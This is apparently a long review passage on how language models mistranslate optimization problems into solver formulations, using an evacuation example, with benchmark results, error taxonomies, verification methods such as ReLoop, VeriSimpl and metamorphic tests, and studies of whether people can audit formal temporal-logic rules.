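People may not always have to do this work by hand. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. An agent that can do this should often be able to do the same for an optimality proof.

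A checkable proof matters more for an AI's own program than for an established solver. Gurobi has many users who would notice if it often gave wrong answers, but a program that an agent has just written has no users yet. If the agent's answer comes with a checkable proof, it is better supported than the usual output of a commercial MILP solver, which comes without one. Where no practical proof exists, as for many of the inventory and queueing problems that Baek studied, people have to judge an algorithm by its test results.

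Each of these checks needs a written formulation. Baek stated the whole problem in the prompt, and Rybin attached the objective and constraints, so both models had an exact statement of what to optimize. If an agent instead answers the coordinator's request with its own search program, it may never write the constraints down separately, and a checker would then have nothing to compare the plan with.

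## How do AI models misstate problems, and how often?

When the LLM omits the minimum of 25 bus trips from the evacuation problem, the solver returns a plan of 20 bus trips and 30 van trips, with a valid proof that it is optimal. The plan would leave some wheelchair users behind, but it looks better than the correct plan because it moves 1,200 people instead of 1,050.

Dropping a constraint can only improve the best value or leave it unchanged, because all the old plans remain available and new ones may join them. A coordinator who compared two drafts and picked the one that moves more people would pick the wrong one. An extra constraint can only worsen the result or leave it unchanged, and a disappointing result at least gives the coordinator a reason to ask questions.

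### Kinds of mistake

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, sort the mistakes that LLMs make in formulations into 83 types. These fall into four families: the objective, the variables, the constraints, and the implementation, where the code doesn't match the mathematical model. In the evacuation, mistakes from each family would have these effects:

| Family | Mistake | Bus trips | Van trips | People moved, as reported |
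|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | Correct formulation | 25 | 15 | 1,050 |
| Objective | Minimizes fuel use instead of maximizing people moved | 25 | 0 | 750 |
| Objective | Swaps the capacities of buses and vans | 25 | 15 | 950 |
| Variables | Allows fractions of a trip | 25 | 15 | 1,050 |
| Constraints | Leaves out the minimum of 25 bus trips | 20 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Constraints | Turns the minimum into a maximum | 20 | 30 | 1,200 |
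| Implementation | Uses an old fuel figure of 80 units | 25 | 5 | 850 |
| Implementation | Prints the two trip counts in the wrong order | 15 | 25 | 1,050 |

This scheme has no separate family for data errors. It counts swapped capacities as an objective error and an outdated number in the code as an implementation error. The error in the last row is especially deceptive because 1,050 is the right value, but a dispatcher who followed the printout would send ten buses too few.

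Some objective errors are harder to spot. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a refrigerated delivery company wants to keep its longest route as short as possible, so that no truck is out for too long. An LLM might minimize total distance instead. The plan would look sensible and save fuel, but one truck could still have a very long route.

Li and colleagues measured how common each family is by having thirteen models formulate the same 484 problems. Operations research experts reviewed all 6,292 results and found at least one mistake in about a third. They found errors in the variables (what can be chosen) in 1,126 formulations, in the implementation in 675, in the constraints (the limits on those choices) in 571, and in the objective (what to optimize) in only 92. More than half of the implementation errors came from one very small model, Qwen3-4B.

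### Four ways to misread a description

Wang and colleagues, the group that compared plain Python with OR-Tools and MiniZinc, looked more closely at how LLMs mistranslate descriptions. They audited 750 wrong answers from OR-Tools programs that GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had written. All the answers broke the actual rules of the problem, and all came from the 12 problems where this happened most. The audit found four causes:

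- In 38% of cases, the LLM had dropped constraints. The descriptions contain between four and ten constraints, some of them in the middle of a paragraph, and the LLM wrote down most of them but skipped one or two.
- In 36%, the answer didn't follow the conventions that the checker expected. In a problem about exchanging kidneys among patient-donor pairs, all three LLMs recorded a pair without an exchange as matched with itself, which the checker rejected.
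- In 16%, the LLM had solved a familiar problem instead of the stated one. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer collects goods from several cities and may skip any city where there is nothing to buy. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour through every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem.
- In 10%, the LLM misread a special value in the data. One table of fuel costs used 0 for a free move, but GPT-5.3-Codex took it to mean that there was no connection, which ruled out every free move.

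The benchmark is partly responsible for the second cause, because its descriptions often didn't specify the convention. In practice, a person could misread a program's output for the same reason. The percentages are also less precise than they look, because the 750 wrong answers came from only about two dozen programs, each run on many sets of data.

Recognizing a familiar type of problem can also help a model supply constraints that the description omits. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4o-mini formulated a problem about sending as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. The description didn't state that the water entering each intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it, and the model left this constraint out. When the researchers prompted it to identify the type of problem, it recognized a maximum flow problem and added the constraint.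 But a model that relies on the problem type may also add standard constraints that don't apply.

LLMs also make these mistakes without a solver. They failed in plain Python on most of the problems that gave them the most trouble with OR-Tools, and there they made errors in the search as well. In a chess puzzle, DeepSeek-V3.2's program tried 20 random starts and then returned an arbitrary path.

### Why error messages don't help

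The debugging loops in most systems can't repair a dropped constraint because the solver still returns "optimal", so the LLM gets no error to act on. A constraint that is too strict is easier to notice. If the LLM wrote a minimum of 35 bus trips, the solver would return "infeasible", since 35 trips need 105 units of fuel, and the IIS would include the faulty minimum. Missing constraints cause an error only when enough are missing to make the objective unbounded.

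*Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate that pure coding errors account for only 21% to 31% of failures. If that is right, these loops leave more than two-thirds of failures unfixed.

An agent could also discover a misreading by going back to the client. In *OR-License*, the test on paid consulting projects, Wang and colleagues let agents question a simulated client at any time. The agents asked between 87% and 98% of their questions before writing any solver code, but the few later questions were often useful. When the model Hy4 preview had a complete draft plan that was still failing its own checks, about 71% of its questions led to a confirmed fix, compared with 11% to 37% of questions asked at the start, depending on the model. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of asking late, because by then the agent has a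 specific problem to ask about.

### Feasible plans for the wrong problem

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gap between how often code runs and how often it is correct. Its benchmark, RetailOpt-190, has 190 problems in which a retailer decides what to order and when, subject to shelf lives, storage limits, delivery times and other constraints that affect one another. A typical problem involves three to five products, four to eight periods and 10 to 30 constraints. Each problem's description contains all the numbers.

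DeepSeek-V3.2's code returned a feasible plan for 91.1% of the problems but the correct objective value for only 0.5%, or one problem out of 190. Claude Opus 4.6's code returned a feasible plan for 72.1% and the correct value for 22.6%. Three smaller models rarely produced a feasible plan and never produced the correct value. A plan counts as feasible here if it meets the constraints the LLM wrote, so it can easily qualify even when the LLM's program leaves out half of the problem's constraints.

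For most problems, an answer had to be within 0.01% of the reference value. Allowing a 1% difference raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score only to 3.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's to 26.8%, so small numerical errors explain little of the gap. Some mistakes concerned how stock ages. LLMs often reversed the count of remaining shelf life, so that fresh goods expired immediately, or charged for storing goods that couldn't be kept past the current period. The benchmark has 38 designs with five sets of numbers each, so one misreading can cause five failures.

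Lian and colleagues then added structured prompts, automatic repairs and their own checks for missing constraints. With these, every program from Claude Opus 4.6 returned a feasible plan, but only 31.1% were correct. Silent failures rose from about half of the problems to more than two-thirds, because many programs that had previously crashed now ran and returned a wrong answer.

### Right values from wrong formulations

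RetailOpt-190, like most benchmarks, counts a formulation as correct if it gives the right objective value. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (Refai and Ahmed, 2025) graded the parts of each formulation instead, measuring how many of the required constraints it included, how many of its constraints belonged there, and how far off its numbers were. GPT-5 did better than LLaMA 3.1 and DeepSeek Math. The quality of the final answer depended mostly on including all the required constraints with the right numbers, while unnecessary constraints mattered less. The study used only four problems, too few to establish how often GPT-5 makes mistakes.

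Refai and Ahmed also describe an aircraft assignment problem in which an LLM's formulation reached the correct objective value with only two of the four required constraints. It included the limits on availability and demand but left out the capacity limits and the requirement that certain variables be 0 or 1. As with the evacuation's trip limit, the missing constraints happened not to change the best value for those numbers.

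Li and colleagues' expert reviews indicate how common this is. Here are six of their thirteen models:

| Model | Right objective value | Correct formulation | Share of right values that came from a wrong formulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.6% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.5% | 81.2% | 5.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% |
| SIRL (7 billion parameters) | 90.3% | 71.9% | 20.4% |
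| Qwen3-32B | 70.9% | 53.5% | 24.5% |
| ORLM (8 billion parameters) | 73.1% | 50.4% | 31.1% |

Across all thirteen models, about one in eight correct objective values came from a wrong formulation. The models' average accuracy would be 76% if scored by objective value, but the experts put it at 67%.

SIRL, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on the solver's results, reached the right value more often than any other model, but six others wrote more correct formulations. A likely reason is that its training rewarded the objective value and ignored the constraints. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B, which had no special training for optimization, reached the right value from an incorrect formulation even more often than SIRL did.

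### Textbook problems and industrial ones

Accuracy falls sharply as problems become more realistic. The table compares three systems by how often each found the reference value. Liu and colleagues' system uses GPT-4o-mini and reviews its own formulations. In *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a small Qwen model keeps a written formulation, runs its code and revises both. Claude Opus 4.6 answered directly in Lian and colleagues' tests.

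| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini with Opt-Verifier (2026) | Qwen3.5-9B with revision (October 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt, short textbook problems | 96.5% | 92.7% | – |
| ComplexOR, varied harder problems | 78.9% | 65.5% | – |
| MAMO, complex linear programs | 66.7% | 38.4% | 70.4% |
| IndustryOR, problems from industry | 45.0% | 47.2% | 66.0% |
| OptMATH, varied and difficult problems | 34.3% | 33.8% | – |
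| RetailOpt-190, interacting constraints | – | – | 22.6% |

The first two columns cover an older model and a small one, so they are weak evidence about the best models. But the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in February 2026, also fell from about 70% to 23% when the constraints interacted.

Industrial problems are much larger. For the benchmark MIPLIB-NL, experts wrote plain-language descriptions of 223 optimization models from the MIPLIB library, each with between a thousand and a million variables. According to *Opt-Agent-Bench* (2026), AI models trained specifically for optimization scored between 0% and 5.5% on it, though such models do well on textbook problems.

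Later models have done much better on realistic work, at least when they could ask questions and test their own plans. In *OR-License* (October 2026), Grok 4.6 delivered plans that met all the client's requirements 88% of the time, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 77% for Claude Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because a hidden program checked the plans themselves. None of these tests covers the models released in November 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

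### Mistakes in the answer keys

The reference answers are often wrong too. Peran and colleagues cite error rates of 15% to 54% for the annotations in common benchmarks, the highest in IndustryOR. They therefore call the published scores "optimistic upper bounds", but wrong reference answers can also lower a score. If 20 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a system that formulates every problem correctly scores 80%.

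By the same arithmetic, a perfect system would score 46% on a benchmark where 54% of the reference values are wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66% on IndustryOR. Either Lian and colleagues used a corrected version, or many of the errors don't change the reference value, or the model sometimes reproduced a wrong answer. The model could do that if it misread a description in the same way as the people or programs that wrote the answer key.

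Some researchers now leave out the doubtful problems. *OptiSkill* (2026), for example, uses only problems that passed a validation based on earlier cleaning work. This makes the scores more trustworthy but harder to compare with older ones. Even scores for the same system can differ widely between papers. Peran and colleagues list the specially trained model LLMOPT at 97.3% on NL4Opt, 85.8% on MAMO's complex problems and 57% on IndustryOR, whereas Liu and colleagues list it at 80.3%, 44.1% and 29.0%. Different versions of the benchmarks or the model could explain the differences.

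Training data can also raise scores. Lian and colleagues suspect that one specially trained model did unusually well on MAMO because its training set, which drew on about 17,000 problems, may have included public benchmark problems.

A system that scores 60% may have formulated fewer than 60% of the problems correctly, because a wrong formulation can still produce the right value, or more than 60%, because the answer key can be wrong. RetailOpt-190's reference formulations are handmade, so errors in the answer key are less likely to explain the low scores on it.

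### Stronger models and shared mistakes

More capable models generally make fewer mistakes on the same problems. Luo and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models of five sizes on nine benchmarks, letting each model run and revise its code. Average accuracy rose from 2.5% for the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) to 65.2% at 9 billion and 71.2% at 27 billion. Some of the levelling off may come from errors in the answer keys, which limit any model's score. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro out of their study because the 484 problems were too easy to produce enough mistakes, but note that both models can still fail on harder problems.

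Larger models do not always formulate problems more accurately. Qwen3-8B wrote correct formulations for 72.1% of Li and colleagues' problems, while the larger Qwen3-32B did so for only 53.5%, mostly because it made errors in the variables.

The kinds of mistake change too. Qwen3-4B's code failed to match its own mathematical model in 82% of cases, but this never happened with DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3.5-Plus. Their mistakes were all in the formulation, where error messages are least likely to reveal them. The pattern in *OR-License* is similar but less consistent. Errors in writing and delivering the code were the largest category for only two of the eleven models, but one of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is among the strongest. Claude Opus 5's largest category was ordinary constraints (43% of its errors), while 69% of Grok 4.6's errors concerned the objective or the handling of uncertainty.

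Running the same model again may not expose its mistakes. Each model in *OR-License* attempted every task five times, and the small variation reported for Claude Opus 5 implies that it failed five or six of the 31 tasks every time and had mixed results on only three. A vote among its five attempts would have left most of its failures uncorrected.

Different models also share mistakes, especially when the problem description makes those mistakes easy to make. In the audit of 750 wrong answers, all three LLMs failed on five of the 12 problems, which accounted for about 60% of the wrong answers. On one of these, a puzzle about placing coins on a grid, each LLM dropped constraints and gave 25 wrong answers. On each of another five problems, only one LLM failed, so comparing the three programs could have revealed the mistake. The five problems that all three LLMs failed had no correct program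 to compare with.

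## Can a misstated problem be caught when no correct version exists?

The surest way to find a mistake in a formulation is to compare it with a correct one, as FLARE does for rewrites, but a new request comes without a correct formulation to compare against.

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, group existing checks by what they rely on. Some rely on a reference formulation written by a person, and others on a second LLM that judges whether the formulation fits the request. The rest use the solver, changing a number and solving the problem again to see whether the answer changes as it should. A new request has no reference formulation, so only the last two kinds of check are available. The second LLM may misread the request in the same way as the LLM that wrote the formulation, and the solver has no information about what the request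 meant.

### A second LLM as reviewer

Opt-Verifier, the system from Liu and colleagues, reviews both the formulation and the solver's answer. Before any modelling, an LLM reads the request and lists the problem type and the constraints it needs. Once the formulation exists, another LLM translates it back into a list of the same kind, and a third compares the two lists. In the evacuation, the first list should include a minimum number of bus trips, which would be missing from the second if the formulation were faulty. To review the answer, one LLM puts the solver's numbers into words and another looks for anything absurd, such as a reservoir that releases more water than it receives. An LLM then uses all the comments to revise the formulation.

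Both reviews help. Removing the comparison of lists lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on IndustryOR from 45% to 29%, and removing the review of the answer lowered it to 41%.

It is less clear how well the reviewers tell correct formulations from faulty ones. Liu and colleagues took 30 correct formulations and made 270 faulty ones by deleting or rewriting parts at random. They report precision of 83% to 92% for comparing lists and 86% to 93% for reviewing the answer, with the lowest figures on the hardest problems. But nine in ten formulations were faulty, so rejecting everything would have been right 90% of the time. The researchers had also written the correct lists by hand, which nobody does for a new request.

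An outside test of Opt-Verifier found many false alarms. In *ORSMT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six Qwen2.5 models write both the mathematics and the code for 3,034 problems. The mathematics and the code matched exactly in 7,867 of the 18,204 results, and 4,588 of those also gave the right objective value. Opt-Verifier's review of the answer objected to 7,001 of the 7,867, so it must have objected to at least 3,700 of the 4,588 with the right value, or about four in five. When used for repair, Opt-Verifier turned 2,139 wrong answers into right ones but also 511 right answers into wrong ones.

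OptArgus, from Li, Guo and colleagues, divides the review among several specialist LLM auditors and gives them its taxonomy of mistakes to look for, but an LLM still has to recognize each mistake.

### Asking about concrete plans

Judging a whole formulation is hard, so *VERISIMPL* (Abdul Rahman, Andrade Cuellar and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver to replace that task with many much easier ones, each judging a single plan.

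For each constraint in the formulation, the solver produces three plans: one that meets the constraint with room to spare, one that meets it exactly and one that breaks it. For the evacuation's fuel limit, these might use 80, 90 and 91 units. An LLM reads the request and one plan at a time, and judges whether the plan is acceptable. It should accept the first two and reject the third. In one example, a faulty formulation for a timber company divided the storage capacity of 200,000 by 10,000, which limited the inventory to 20. To break this limit, the solver produced a plan with an inventory of 21, but the LLM could tell from the request that 21 was acceptable.

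These questions don't test the objective, so VeriSimpl also shows the LLM the solver's best plan with one number hidden. Given 25 bus trips and 15 van trips, the LLM should work out that they move 1,050 people. If the formulation had swapped the capacities of buses and vans, the solver's figure would be 950, and the mismatch would count against the formulation.

VeriSimpl scores up to ten candidate formulations in this way and uses the best. Across four benchmarks, this raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 65.5% for GPT-4o and from 62.5% to 72.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

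The score also gives some indication of when to trust the result. When a formulation passed every question, GPT-4o's answer was right 91.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's was right 78.5% of the time. But only 34% of GPT-4o's right answers and 23% of DeepSeek-R1's came from formulations that passed every question, so a person would still have to check most of the correct formulations.

A few wrong formulations passed every check, mainly because the formulation and the LLM that answered the questions relied on the same misreading. In a shift-scheduling problem, for example, both used the same wrong meaning of "start time". Abdul Rahman and colleagues also point out that no question covers a requirement that the formulation omits. If the formulation left out the wheelchair constraint, VeriSimpl's questions would cover only fuel and trip slots. One of the plans might have too few buses, and the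 LLM might detect this, but there is no guarantee.

### Pushing a number to an extreme

ReLoop, from Lian and colleagues, looks for missing parts by testing how the solver's answer responds. An LLM first lists the constraints and the cost or revenue terms in the request. For each one, a program changes the number behind it drastically. It multiplies capacities and costs by 0.001, demands and revenues by 100, and other numbers by 0.01. The solver then runs again, and the program calculates

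*r* = |new value − old value| / |old value|.

If *r* is below 5%, the constraint or term is probably missing, and ReLoop prompts the LLM to repair the formulation. If *r* is between 5% and 30%, ReLoop only records the result. If *r* is above 30% or the problem becomes infeasible, ReLoop treats the constraint or term as present.

In the evacuation example, multiplying the minimum of 25 bus trips by 100 gives 2,500, which makes a correct formulation infeasible. A formulation that omits the minimum still produces a plan that moves 1,200 people, so *r* is zero and ReLoop triggers a repair.

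However, ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the objective value by more than 4%, because repairs can also do damage. Adding the missing minimum lowers the number of people moved from 1,200 to 1,050, a change of 12.5%. Under the rule as Lian and colleagues describe it, ReLoop would undo this correct repair.

On MAMO's complex linear programs, ReLoop's tests raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 75.4% to 79.8%, correcting 11 formulations and breaking two that had been right. They didn't raise its accuracy on RetailOpt-190. Most of the mistakes there were in how the LLM had broken down the whole problem, and formulations with such mistakes can still give plausible results when tested with extreme numbers. ReLoop also can't detect when a number is the wrong size. The same LLM both writes the formulation and lists the constraints to test, so it may overlook the wheelchairs both times.

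The 5% threshold also causes false alarms. Li and Hai give the example of a bakery chain that can operate up to three depots. The cheapest plan costs $2,760 a week and leaves the Aston depot closed. Cutting Aston's capacity to almost zero does not change the plan's cost, so ReLoop's rule flags a correct formulation.

No other threshold would solve this. Suppose a customer needs one crate and a warehouse has room for 1,000. Cutting the capacity to a thousandth of that still leaves room for the crate, so the cost doesn't change and any threshold above zero produces a false alarm. With a threshold of zero, the rule would never flag anything.

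### Tests that a correct formulation cannot fail

Li and Hai therefore replace the threshold with relations that every faithful formulation must satisfy. They start from the role each number plays in the request, such as a capacity, a requirement, a cost, a reward, a share of a total, or a rate like fuel per trip. The role determines how the best value can change when the number does.

The simplest relation to check is the direction in which the best result moves when a limit changes. Raising a capacity or dropping a constraint can never make the best plan worse, and raising a requirement can never make it better. For example, if the town needs 26 bus trips instead of 25, the best evacuation moves 1,020 people instead of 1,050, which is consistent with this rule. Now suppose the LLM has turned the minimum of 25 into a maximum. The solver plans 20 bus trips and 30 van trips, which move 1,200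 people. Lowering the supposed requirement to 15 reduces the total to 1,150. Loosening a requirement can never reduce the total, so the formulation must be wrong. Lowering it only to 22 would not change the result, so the check would miss the mistake.

Curvature describes how the gain changes with each equal increase in a limit. In a linear program that maximizes something, duality implies that the gain can stay the same or shrink but never grow. For example, the shadow price of fuel falls from 20 people per unit to 5 once the town has 100 units. Whole-number variables can break this pattern, so the test first drops the whole-number requirement.

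Some tests set a number to an extreme value for which the outcome is certain. If a van trip used a million units of fuel, no van could run, so the best value must equal the best value without vans, which is 900 people in 30 bus trips. If the LLM had fixed the van's fuel use at 1 in the code instead of using the number from the request, the program would still report 1,050. Similarly, if a problem only minimizes costs and every requirement is set to zero, the cost must normally be zero.

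Symmetry tests swap all the numbers of two interchangeable things. Suppose vans with ramps arrive and the town drops the bus minimum, so buses and vans play the same part in the formulation. If the best plan moves 1,200 people, the best plan after buses and vans swap capacity and fuel use must also move 1,200. Now suppose the LLM's formulation wrongly multiplies the bus capacity by ten. The solver reports 9,000 people before the swap and 10,000 after it, which exposes the error. Tests that change one number at a time would miss it, because the faulty formulation behaves just like a correct one for bigger buses.

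Li and Hai prove that a faithful formulation passes all of these tests. If the roles are right, a failure therefore means the formulation is wrong, and it also shows which number and relation are involved. Passing doesn't prove that a formulation is correct, since many faulty ones also pass. An average check takes 25 solver runs and about 14 milliseconds.

### The missing wheelchair constraint

The best way to expose a missing requirement is to raise that requirement to an impossible level. If the town needed 1,000 bus trips, it would need at least 3,000 units of fuel, so a faithful formulation would be infeasible. The formulation without the bus minimum would still give an answer of 1,200 people. These results contradict each other, so the test needs no threshold for how much two answers must differ.

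But the test is valid only if the tester knows that a correct formulation would become infeasible. Li and Hai confirm this by first solving a reference formulation. A new request has no reference formulation, so their system skips the test.

Li and Hai took 326 reference formulations of textbook problems from NL4Opt and made 6,947 faulty versions, each with one error. They compared their tests with their own version of ReLoop's rule, which left out the repair step. The table shows the share of formulations each method flagged.

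| | Tests with a reference | Tests without a reference | ReLoop's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct formulation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits or requirements swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimizes instead of maximizing, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
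| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |

With a reference, the tests caught 56.1% of errors of the five core kinds (all those in the table except the last). They also caught 40.4% of the errors that left the best value unchanged, which a comparison with an answer key would miss. They raised no false alarms, whereas ReLoop's rule flagged more than half of the correct formulations.

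Without a reference, the tests caught no missing constraints. A formulation that lacks the bus minimum is internally consistent, so it passes every remaining test, just as a correct formulation for a town without wheelchair users would. Missing constraints were the largest cause of wrong answers in the audit by Wang and colleagues.

A simpler check can fill part of the gap. In Li and Hai's full system, an LLM first lists every number in the request, and the system rejects any formulation that omits one. This would catch the missing minimum if the coordinator had mentioned it and the LLM had listed the 25. But the check can miss a deleted constraint that the formulation hadn't tied to a number on the list. Li and Hai deleted one such constraint, which let the bakery's Brook depot ship only if it was open. The reported cost fell from $2,760 to $2,150, and no test failed.

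The tests miss other mistakes even with a reference. If an LLM invents a limit of 500 van trips, the limit has no effect in any test where the town runs fewer than 500. It would matter only if someone reused the formulation for a much larger fleet. The tests also can't detect that an LLM has doubled the whole objective, an error that leaves the plan unchanged but doubles the reported number of people.

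### When the roles are wrong

The guarantee of no false alarms depends on knowing the role of every number. The benchmark's annotations gave these roles for the 326 reference formulations, but an LLM has to read them from the text of a new request.

Suppose the LLM that writes the tests reads the 25 bus trips as a maximum. The tests would then expect that raising the number increases the number of people moved or leaves it unchanged. In a correct formulation, raising it reduces the number of people moved, so the tests would flag that formulation as wrong. If the LLM that writes the formulation makes the same mistake, the wrong formulation passes. Solver-based tests can therefore miss a shared misreading, just as LLM reviewers can.

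Li and Hai measured the effect by having Qwen2.5-7B read the roles and write eight formulations for each NL4Opt problem. The tests flagged 155 of the 562 formulations with the right objective value. An LLM examined all 155, and people audited the serious and doubtful cases and a sample of the rest:

| What the examination found | Formulations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The test had found a real mistake in how the formulation used a number | 5 | 3.2% |
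| The role was wrong, but the formulation had another defect | 31 | 20.0% |
| The role was wrong and the formulation was faithful | 119 | 76.8% |

Only 23.2% of these flags were on formulations with real structural defects, and most of those were correct only by luck. A typical error was to read a rate, such as fuel per trip, as a requirement.

These formulations all had the right value, so real defects were bound to be rarer among them than among all flagged formulations. Overall, 62.7% of the flags on NL4Opt fell on formulations with a wrong value. The researchers then added a rule that skips a test when the formulation uses the number in a way that contradicts its supposed role. The rule raised that share to 92.0% and cut the flags on formulations with the right value from 155 to 13. But the share of wrong-value formulations that the tests caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

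### Comparing the tests with LLM reviewers

Li and Hai also gave 132 faulty and 60 correct formulations to several LLM reviewers:

| Method | Faulty formulations flagged | Correct formulations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, majority of five reviews | 93.2% | 11.7% |
| ReLoop's rule | 78.8% | 56.7% |
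| Li and Hai's tests, with a reference | 47.7% | 0.0% |

The strongest reviewer, DeepSeek-V4-flash, found far more mistakes than the tests did. There were 108 faulty formulations, excluding two kinds of error that the tests by design can't detect. Voting over five reviews, DeepSeek-V4-flash caught 105 of them, and the tests caught only one that it missed.

The tests raise flags that nobody has to take on trust. Most of DeepSeek-V4-flash's false objections were to correct formulations that allowed fractions where the reference allowed them too, and it stated these objections as confidently as its correct ones. Li and Hai suggest acting on the tests' flags first and treating the LLM's objections as advice.

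This experiment is a weak test of shared blind spots. A program inserted the errors, so a reviewer had no particular reason to overlook them, as it might if an LLM had made them by misreading a request. A better test is DeepSeek-V4-flash's review of formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B. It caught 96.5% of those with a wrong value, but it also objected to 35.6% of those with the right one. Because the reviewer was much stronger than the author, these results don't show how well a leading model would review its own work or that of another leading model.

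Whether false alarms matter depends on the stakes. Li and Hai compare the cost of using a wrong formulation with the cost of having someone review a flag. On Qwen2.5-7B's formulations, their tests are worth using once a wrong formulation costs more than 1.41 times as much as a review. ReLoop's rule catches more mistakes but flags 3,508 of the 5,769 formulations, while theirs flag 1,094. ReLoop's rule still becomes cheaper once a wrong formulation costs at least 1.75 times as much as a review, not counting the time that a more specific flag would save. A failed evacuation costs far more than that. For such a decision, having someone review every formulation makes more sense than relying on a test chosen for its few false alarms.

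### What a second formulation adds

Another way to look for mistakes is to formulate the problem more than once and compare the best values. If the values differ by more than a change of units, at least one formulation is wrong. This comparison doesn't require a known correct version.

Voting among formulations from the same LLM helps only a little. On NL4Opt, a single attempt by Qwen2.5-7B was right 35.1% of the time, and the most common value among eight attempts was right 39.3% of the time. For about half of the problems, none of the eight attempts was right, so no vote could have succeeded. Voting improved DeepSeek-V4-flash's accuracy from 82.4% to 83.2% on NL4Opt and from 25.9% to 27.1% on IndustryOR, where at least one attempt was right for only 32.9% of the problems.

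Comparing only the best values also misses differences that don't affect them, such as the evacuation's trip limit. Zhang and colleagues compare the formulations themselves. An SMT solver looks for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids, and then for two plans that the versions rank differently. If it finds neither, and both versions have feasible plans, the versions are equivalent for the numbers in the problem. Within ten seconds, the method gave an answer for 94.6% of the 3,034 problems, but for only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints.

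They apply this to the mathematics and the code that an LLM writes in the same response. Suppose the mathematics includes the bus minimum but the code doesn't. The SMT solver might return 20 bus trips and 30 van trips, a plan that satisfies the code but violates the bus minimum in the mathematics. An ordinary program can then rebuild the code from the mathematics without another LLM call.

Consistency was much easier to achieve than correctness. The full repair process raised the share of results in which the mathematics and code matched from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share with the right answer rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%. Fewer than half of the matching pairs gave the right answer. The mathematics and code both came from the same reading of the request, so they could match even if that reading omitted the wheelchairs.

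A second formulation would be more useful if it came from a different LLM or a person who had seen only the request. Comparing the two formulations can reveal a mistake only if they don't share it, and even different LLMs share some mistakes. But when the formulations differ, the SMT solver can produce a concrete plan that only one of them allows. An agent could then ask the coordinator whether 20 bus trips would be acceptable, and the coordinator could answer without reading either formulation.

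## Can people audit what the solver was given?

A coordinator who reads the evacuation's formulation might notice that it has no minimum for bus trips. Much of the case for solvers depends on this kind of inspection. Several experiments have tested whether people can find flaws in formal rules, and the results are mostly discouraging.

### Experiments with temporal logic

Engineers often describe what a robot may do in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some point" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic (STL) also includes times and quantities, so a rule can require a robot to stay two squares away from an opponent for the next 30 steps. Researchers often call such rules interpretable. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this kind of claim, and none had tested it on people.

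They then tested it on 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case had a starting position and a set of STL rules for the blue team's movements. Participants had to say whether every plan that followed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could follow the rules.

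Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the cases in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. Wrongly approving a rule is the mistake to worry about in an audit, because a formulation without the wheelchair constraint also allows something it should forbid.

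Participants saw the rules as formulas, as indented English or as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were also very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A follow-up experiment tested whether making people work through examples would improve the results. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had 55 adults each judge ten sets of rules for a similar game as "valid" or "invalid". Some participants had to draw three routes that followed the rules and won before answering "valid", or one that followed the rules and lost before answering "invalid". For one group of these participants, a program rejected any route that broke the rules.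 This group was right 67% of the time, compared with 66% for those who drew routes without feedback and 62% for those who drew none. The differences were not significant, and guessing would have scored 50%. The averages leave out eight people who gave up.

Examples could even mislead. When the rules allowed a loss, participants who got the answer wrong were more likely than those who got it right to have drawn routes that followed the rules. Someone can easily find three winning routes and overlook a losing one. One participant's better method was to imagine that the robot was trying to get caught.

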